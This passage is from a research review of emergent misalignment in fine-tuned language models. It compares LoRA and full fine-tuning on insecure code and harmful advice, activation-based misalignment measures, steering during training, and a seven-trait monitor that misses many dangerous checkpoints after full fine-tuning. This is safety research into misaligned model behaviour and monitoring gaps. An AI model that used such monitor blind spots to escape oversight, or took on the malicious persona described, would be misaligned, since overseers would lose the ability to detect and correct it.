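The fully fine-tuned models often answered ordinary questions with code, which might have hidden some misalignment. To check this, Drake and Eberstadt asked a fully fine-tuned coding version of the model to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

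The models with smaller shifts had learned at least as much from the training data. Insecure code, the behaviour the data demonstrated, became more common between rank 1 (1.4%) and rank 64 (5.4%), though not steadily. So the shift seems to measure the broad trait rather than how thoroughly the model learned its narrow task. It would mislead someone who wants a model organism of insecure coding in particular.

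Another experiment by Drake and Eberstadt avoids the confounding with rank. They trained rank-32 adapters on the same insecure code, but used a form of inoculation prompting, describing the task in each prompt as a legitimate security exercise. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero, and the shift along the misalignment direction fell close to zero. The rank was the same with and without inoculation, so it can't explain why misalignment and the shift fell together. But Kwon and colleagues found that inoculated models can misbehave badly when the prompt includes the training instruction again, so a shift near zero on ordinary prompts may not mean that the trait is gone.

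Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from the misaligned and aligned answers of models they had misaligned with LoRA, whereas the earlier studies mostly used prompts. Their direction might therefore partly represent LoRA training itself, which would favour LoRA. This is unlikely, because LoRA training on harmless, secure code produced a cosine of about zero.

### The negative shift belongs to the method

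Drake and Eberstadt trained a control for every insecure-code model, using the same method and the same coding requests but with safe answers. Under full fine-tuning, the controls moved about as far against the misalignment direction as the insecure-code models did. Over four training runs of the chat model, the average cosine was −0.073 for the insecure-code models and −0.065 for the controls. The gap of 0.008 is much smaller than the variation between runs.

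Full fine-tuning on code therefore seems to produce a negative shift in this model whether or not the code is safe, so the shift doesn't mean that insecure code made the model better behaved. After subtracting its control's shift, the fully fine-tuned model has a shift of about zero, which fits its misalignment rate of 0.3%. The LoRA model keeps nearly all of its +0.11 because its control didn't move along the direction. (Subtracting cosines is only approximate, since the drifts differ in length.) This makes the matched control especially useful when organisms come from different training methods.

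The unit matters here too. In raw units, the rank-1 model shifted by +15.1 and the fully fine-tuned one by −16.1, which looks like a near-perfect reversal. But the total drift was 88 units at rank 1 and 154 after full fine-tuning:

$$\frac{15.1}{88} \approx 0.17 \qquad\qquad \frac{-16.1}{154} \approx -0.10$$

The raw shifts look symmetric only because the fully fine-tuned model moved 1.75 times as far overall.

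In both models, most of the drift lay in other directions. Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement along an "alignment axis", which runs from the base model to the chat model made from it. All four kinds of fine-tuned chat model (LoRA or full, secure or insecure code) moved back towards the base model, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, so this axis accounts for more than half of each squared drift. Similarly, Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on almost anything makes a chat model more like its base model. A shift measured along a direction that overlaps with the alignment axis would therefore be large in all four, including the fully fine-tuned models, which moved back as far as any but almost never gave misaligned answers.

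Full fine-tuning might also have changed how the model encodes information, so that the old direction no longer represented misalignment. There is some reason to worry about this, because in the reinforcement learning run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), full fine-tuning changed the weights about seven times as much as LoRA did. It also altered the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors and which LoRA left unchanged. Drake and Eberstadt reply that a mere change of encoding should shrink the projection towards zero, not reverse its sign. That is persuasive if the change is roughly random, but a systematic change could produce either sign.

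### A cheap solution and a dedicated one

Drake and Eberstadt think that low-rank training uses the misalignment direction as a shortcut. A rank-1 adapter has little capacity to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code, but the model already represents something like a malicious character, which is somewhat more likely to write such code. Moving the model towards that character is an easy way to lower the training error, but it also makes the model broadly misaligned. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill directly, so it doesn't need the shortcut.

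They tested this by pushing the activations along the misalignment direction and measuring how the error on the training data changed. A negative slope means that moving towards misalignment reduces the error. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, it was about −0.004 for insecure code, so the shortcut no longer helped. The slope for secure code is a small problem for this account, because it suggests that much of the initial benefit comes from something other than insecurity, perhaps from writing code at all.

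Other results count against two simpler explanations. Full fine-tuning might have made the model misaligned and then corrected it, but no more than 0.75% of answers were misaligned at any of the eight checkpoints. Full fine-tuning might also have changed the weights too much, but when Drake and Eberstadt penalised large changes, misalignment stayed at or below about 1%, even with the strongest penalties, which stopped the model from learning to write insecure code.

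On this account, the trait shift partly measures which solution training found. Two organisms trained on identical data can have very different shifts if only one used the malicious character.

### Strong misalignment after full fine-tuning

The results for insecure code don't rule out that full fine-tuning could make a model strongly misaligned and still give it a small or negative shift, which is the most worrying possibility for the measure. Bad medical advice allows a test of this, because after full fine-tuning on it, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice.

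Drake and Eberstadt report that training on bad medical advice moved the activations towards misalignment, and much more strongly than along an unrelated direction for sentiment. Good medical advice had a much weaker effect. They summarise the contrast as 9.5 times against 2.6 times, rather than with the cosine they use for insecure code, so we can't place these models in the table above. The result shows that full fine-tuning doesn't always move a model away from misalignment, but we can't tell from it whether a model with 22% misaligned answers has a larger shift than the rank-1 model with 10.4%.

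Projecting the weights was much less informative. The change in the medical model's weights pointed along the misalignment direction only 1.2 times as strongly as along the sentiment direction. Drake and Eberstadt treat this result as inconclusive and rely on the activations. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also tested a measure based on weights. They alternately misaligned and realigned Qwen2.5-14B with financial advice, and tracked sudden turns in the path of the adapter's weights. A sharp turn appeared during the first phase but not in the later ones, so this measure didn't consistently track misalignment.

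The activation shift also depends on choosing the right misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a separate direction for each of four kinds of training data: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They first rescaled the activations so that the few dimensions with the most variation wouldn't dominate the comparison. The code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so noise doesn't explain the low values.

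In this rescaled space, a model that moved purely along the medical direction would show 27% of that movement along the code direction and 10% along the sports direction. A strongly misaligned model could therefore show a small shift along the chosen direction just because the researcher derived that direction from different training data. Behavioural results also support this. Removing the medical direction from the fully fine-tuned medical model while it ran reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code direction didn't eliminate the misalignment.

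Drake and Eberstadt did find another measurement that put the fully fine-tuned models in the right order. They calculated how much the training error still depended on the misalignment direction once training had finished:

| Training data | Size of the slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Reckless sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
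| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

A separate rating of how openly harmful the data looked did not predict the order. It put the sports advice highest, but that advice caused less misalignment than the financial or medical advice. The slope measures how useful the direction is for the training task, not how far the activations moved. It comes from four datasets with one run for each model, and Drake and Eberstadt call it tentative.

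### Steering away from misalignment made it worse

Steering a model during training can have the opposite of the intended effect. Drake and Eberstadt trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the misalignment direction. The misalignment rate was about 50% with the stronger of two steering doses, compared with about 24% without steering, and the increase was 23 to 27 percentage points in each of three runs. Steering along random directions of the same length gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, so general disturbance to training doesn't explain the increase.

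Their explanation is that training compensated for the steering. In a simplified version, suppose the training data call for a total movement $t$ along the misalignment direction, the steering supplies $s$, and the weights have to supply the rest, $w$:

$$w + s = t \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = t - s$$

If $t$ is 1 and there is no steering, the weights learn a movement of 1. If steering supplies −4 during training, the weights must learn a movement of 5 to fit the same data. When the steering stops after training, the movement of 5 remains, so the model is more misaligned than it would have been without steering.

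If so, the steered models should also have larger trait shifts. Comparing their shifts with those of the unsteered models would be a good test of the measure, because the data and the number of weights are the same and only the steering differs.

The equation also predicts that steering towards a trait during training should reduce how much of the trait the model learns, since the weights have less to change. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, also proposed this method, known as preventative steering. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested it on three models trained on sycophantic or hallucinating answers. Ordinary fine-tuning gave trait expression scores between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy fell to between 28% and 76%, and hallucination to between 70% and 95%. Steering therefore prevented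 only part of the trait, and how much it prevented varied greatly between models.

Their results also show that steering can change behaviour other than the trait. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering towards hallucination during training cut the success rate of one set of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77.3%. Most of the change in refusals came at levels of steering that left hallucination above 96%. In these models, a shift along the hallucination vector may therefore be a better indicator of refusal than of hallucination.

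The equation casts doubt on one of Drake and Eberstadt's other conclusions. They steered Qwen2.5-7B towards misalignment while training it on insecure code, and found no more misalignment than with random steering. They take this as evidence that steering a model along a trait's direction during training can't instill the trait. But if training compensates for the steering, the weights would learn to push the other way, and we should expect little misalignment.

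The shift is also a less independent measure of the result when the training method manipulates the direction, as with the reinforcement learning against a sycophancy judge described earlier. A behavioural score is a safer way to compare trait strength in models trained this way.

### Similar drift in smaller models

Nghiem and colleagues found that misalignment rose with adapter rank instead of falling. They trained adapters of rank 4, 16 and 128 on sycophantic answers, insecure code and bad medical advice, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Misalignment was 7% at rank 4, 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128.

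| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |

The direction of the drift hardly changed with rank. The lowest cosine similarity to the rank-16 version of the same model was 0.95 at rank 4 and 0.89 at rank 128. Cosine similarity ignores length, though, so these figures don't show whether the trait shifts grew along with misalignment.

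Nghiem and colleagues also fully fine-tuned each model three times on risky financial advice and three times on subtle misinformation. All 24 resulting models gave misaligned answers, at rates between 17% and 37%. On the misinformation data, Qwen's rate was 12% to 18% with LoRA and 28% to 34% with full fine-tuning. The activation drifts under the two methods pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.91 and a median of 0.98.

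Drift along the main axis built up over about 60 training steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning. Once the drift levelled off, its size could no longer be used to tell how far training had progressed. A shift of a given size can therefore correspond to a different stage of misalignment under each method.

This affected the seven-trait monitor described in the previous section. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on LoRA runs and applied it unchanged to the fully fine-tuned models. The two versions that had done best on LoRA models missed 21.5% and 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints, up from about 2% on LoRA models. They raised almost no false alarms and still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones well, scoring 0.92 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance.

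The main problem was that the predicted misalignment rates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% reduced the random forest version's misses from 21.7% to 8.9%, with 2.6% false alarms. But the researchers chose that threshold using the test results, so someone without labelled full fine-tuning runs couldn't count on doing as well. The shift can still help rank fully fine-tuned models, but converting it into a misalignment rate requires new calibration.

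Lowering the threshold wouldn't prevent every miss. Full fine-tuning on number sequences left Llama with an average misalignment rate of 9.3%, whereas LoRA training on the same data kept it below the 6% threshold. Every version of the monitor missed 23 dangerous checkpoints in these full fine-tuning runs, more than a quarter of all the random forest's misses. Drift after training on number sequences was small, so this is probably the closest example in either study of a model with real but modest misalignment and little drift to reveal it.

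### What could reconcile the two studies

The training data probably explain much of the difference in behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt found the reversal with insecure code, where the harm is hidden in technical details. The fully fine-tuned models that became strongly misaligned in the other study were trained on plainly bad advice. Full fine-tuning also misaligned Drake and Eberstadt's medical models, which fits this explanation.

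Results from other groups agree. Rao and colleagues misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice using both a rank-1 adapter and a larger rank-32 one. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how unsafe behaviour spreads from one subject to others. They trained five models on bad medical advice or reckless sports advice and found that the rates in two subjects approximately follow

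$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of unsafe answers in the training subject, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share in another subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve. A larger slope $\beta$ means that unsafe behaviour spreads more readily as the model learns it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes under LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. If the two lines have the same intercept, then when both methods produce 84% unsafe answers in the training subject, their shares in another subject would differ by at most about 5 percentage points. With openly harmful data, choosing LoRA or full fine-tuning seems to have little effect on how far the behaviour spreads.

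Model size also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their insecure-code experiment on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment was about 2% or less at every LoRA rank. The pattern from the 32B model might therefore never appear in a study of 7B to 9B models. The rates that Nghiem and colleagues report for each rank can't settle this, because their rank experiment also included data other than code.

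But size and data together don't give a general rule. Wang and colleagues found substantial misalignment and a more active toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o after training it on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt describe this as full fine-tuning and accept it as an apparent counterexample. They suggest that insecure code may lie closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure that distance. When they trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, it learned to write more insecure code, but only 1.7% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control.

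The studies may conflict less over direction than they seem to, because they compare different things. The cosine of at least 0.91 appears to compare lists of seven trait shifts, not whole activation vectors. The cosine between two random lists of seven numbers typically has a magnitude of about 0.38, compared with 0.016 for random vectors of 4,096 numbers. The seven traits also overlap, and harmless mathematics training moved Llama and Gemma along nearly the same line as harmful training. A high cosine between LoRA and full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that both moved the model towards malice in particular.

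Drake and Eberstadt also found almost identical cosines for LoRA and full fine-tuning along their alignment axis. The methods differed only along the misalignment direction, which was nearly perpendicular to that axis. Perhaps the main axis in the seven-trait study mostly represents the loss of chat training, which both methods cause. Testing this would require projecting a single set of models onto both sets of directions, because directions from different models aren't comparable.

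The LoRA settings add some uncertainty. Nghiem and colleagues attached adapters only to the parts of each layer that compute queries and values, which control how the model draws on earlier tokens. They also multiplied each adapter's output by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is normally 64. If $\alpha$ stayed at 64, the multiplier fell from 16 at rank 4 to 0.5 at rank 128. Drake and Eberstadt used a variant that divides $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead, so raising the rank didn't make quite the same change in the two studies.

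### Training only some layers

Which layers a researcher trains can matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models by changing only three consecutive layers. When they trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Training only late layers could therefore make a model give unsafe medical advice with less effect on its answers about other subjects.

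Activations at a given layer depend only on the text and on the layers up to that point. If training changes only the last three of 48 layers, then for the same text, every activation before those layers is the same as in the starting model. The trait shift measured at the last prompt token of a middle layer would therefore be exactly zero, however unsafe the model's medical advice had become. Averaging activations over each model's own answers could still give a shift, but only because the answers differ.

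Researchers can easily make this mistake if they choose a layer in the usual way, by picking the one where steering has the strongest effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-14B produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers, so a researcher using this method would read the activations before any of the trained layers. To compare organisms with different trained layers, researchers would have to read the activations after the last layer that training changed in any of them.
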